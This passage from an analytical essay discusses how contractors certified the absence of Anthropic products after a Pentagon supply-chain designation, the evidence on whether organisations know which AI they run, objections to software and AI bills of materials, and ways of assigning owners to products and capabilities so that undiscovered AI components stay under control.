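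Some of the certificates also gave companies no way to say they were unsure. Mayer Brown saw versions that offered a subcontractor two options. It could certify that a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its suppliers had verified the absence of Anthropic products, or it could report that it had found some and attach a removal plan. Neither option was accurate for a company that had searched carefully and found nothing but still couldn't vouch for its suppliers. Another form was so badly drafted that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. Many questionnaires cited the law against false statements to the government, so a careless answer carried legal risk.

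The law firm advised contractors to check each contract for clauses that applied, then sort their use of Anthropic products into contract work, business systems that supported it, and unrelated commercial work. If a request was too broad, they could give a narrower answer, stating which systems they had reviewed and what they had assumed. Such an answer is close to recording a known unknown, and is more useful to the recipient than a confident "no".

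After an appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September, attorneys at Blank Rome went further, advising contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to assess whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely. The designation doesn't require this, because it doesn't cover commercial work outside defence contracts. But a company may find it easier to verify that nobody uses Claude at all than that nobody uses it for defence customers.

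The Pentagon stopped using Claude later than its original target of the end of August because Claude was part of several systems, according to a BBC report of 5 October relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. One was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir. Palantir's technology chief said the replacement had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, though Palantir has an interest in not reporting a disruption. The Pentagon knew Claude was in Maven, so the delay reflects the difficulty of removing it rather than finding it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* similarly argues that the hardest part is reworking what people have built around the model.

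Nobody seems to have reported how many contractors found Claude somewhere unexpected, how many certified its absence, or how many of those certifications were wrong, so we can't tell from the episode how well inventories work. The government could learn a good deal by scanning the systems of a small random sample of contractors and comparing the findings with their certificates.

A federal court in California blocked one of the two designations in March and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the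 request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). It was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Contractors still have to look for Claude unless the full court rehears the case and reverses the ruling.

### Whether organisations know which AI they run

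This is difficult to measure with a survey, because people can't report AI they don't know about. Many of the available figures also come from companies that sell tools for finding it.

The US Census Bureau has no such interest, and its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses. Until late 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover any business function, and the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. Firms can't have adopted AI that fast, so most of the increase must come from the new wording. Respondents can answer that they don't know, but a manager who is unaware of the model in Tallysheet's program would probably answer no.

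In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office examined the AI inventories that federal agencies had to compile and found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses of AI. The audit is now old, and it mainly checked what agencies had listed, so it is weak evidence about AI they had missed. Still, these were large organisations with a specific duty to keep an inventory, and a twelve-person company without that duty is unlikely to do better.

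A better study would ask organisations to list their AI, then scan a sample of their machines and products and compare the results with the list. No published survey seems to have done this. Until one does, any figure for how many organisations know which AI they run mostly measures how many are confident that they know.

### Three objections to bills of materials

The most common complaint about bills of materials is that nobody reads them. When the Office of Management and Budget withdrew its software attestation rules in January, it argued that they had put compliance ahead of real security. Friedman and Leiserson partly agree, writing that the records do little by themselves to improve a customer's security, but they argue that the records make it possible to understand new risks and respond quickly.

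A software bill of materials (SBOM) can be useful even if nobody opens it for months. But there is little evidence that organisations with SBOMs respond faster, and an unused list may be wrong when someone needs it. Buyers could easily test a supplier by asking once a year, without warning, whether its product contains a certain package, and timing the answer.

A second objection is that small projects will have to do the work. European law largely spares unpaid maintainers, as the table of roles shows, and moves the burden to companies like Tallysheet. Generating an SBOM during a build takes little effort once someone has set it up, but checking the list and answering questions about it takes longer, particularly if each customer wants something different. The Anthropic certificates are good evidence of this, since one company could receive several different forms in the same week. Friedman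 and Leiserson likewise expect AIBOM requirements without a common standard to raise costs for suppliers and customers. This is a stronger argument for agreeing on one format before making the lists compulsory than for having no lists, because customers who get no list send questionnaires instead.

Concerns about trade secrets have already changed one US rule. The Commerce Department planned to require car makers and importers to submit an annual bill of materials showing that connected vehicles had no prohibited parts linked to China or Russia. Morgan Lewis reports that the department dropped the requirement after companies objected that the information was sensitive. Companies now certify that they have investigated their supply chains, and they keep the supporting documents in case the department asks for them.

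That compromise protects secrets, but customers can't search a document in the supplier's files. It also isn't needed for every fact. A supplier may have good reasons to hide its training data or system prompt, but it reveals much less by disclosing that a product contains a model, what data the model receives and what the model can change. In Tallysheet's case there is almost nothing to protect, because anyone can download bill-format and pay-notes.

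### An owner for each component, product or capability

Even if the law makes the association the deployer, somebody who works there has to notice the false offer of instalments and prevent another. The association could appoint owners in at least three ways.

An organization could assign an owner to every component. The 48 AI projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured had about 240 transitive packages each, so one person would own hundreds of packages and know little about most of them. The method also fails for components nobody has found. Pay-notes would have had no owner, because nobody at the association or Tallysheet knew about it. Component owners make more sense for a few shared parts, such as a gateway to hosted models.

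Assigning an owner to each product is more practical. Someone in the finance department already manages the invoicing program, hears complaints about it and can telephone Tallysheet. That person automatically becomes responsible for anything an update adds, including a model that no inventory lists, which is a large advantage when nobody decided to add the model. But the owner may not recognise a language model, and some agents work across several products. For example, a coding agent with access to e-mail and the tenants' database doesn't clearly belong to the owner of either system.

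The association could also appoint an owner for each thing its software can do to people, money or records, such as closing a repair request, changing a tenant's balance or making a tenant an offer. A program would need the owner's agreement before doing any of these, whether or not it contains AI. The owner of "making an offer" could require every reminder to use approved wording and have a check hold back any letter that differs. That check would have stopped the instalment letter even though nobody knew about the model.

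Capability owners need technical support to be effective. The model in the repairs program closed requests through an existing database account, so an owner would not have been asked for any new permission. The association would have to give automated closures a separate account, or hold them until staff confirm them. Capability owners can also miss AI that influences people without acting itself, such as the summaries that led some staff to stop reading tenants' messages.

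The best arrangement for an organisation of this size is probably an owner for every product, plus capability owners for the five or ten actions that would be hardest to undo. The product owner is responsible for any AI that arrives in the product, and the capability owners limit the damage it can do before anyone finds it. Both need permission to turn a feature off straight away, without first establishing who installed it.
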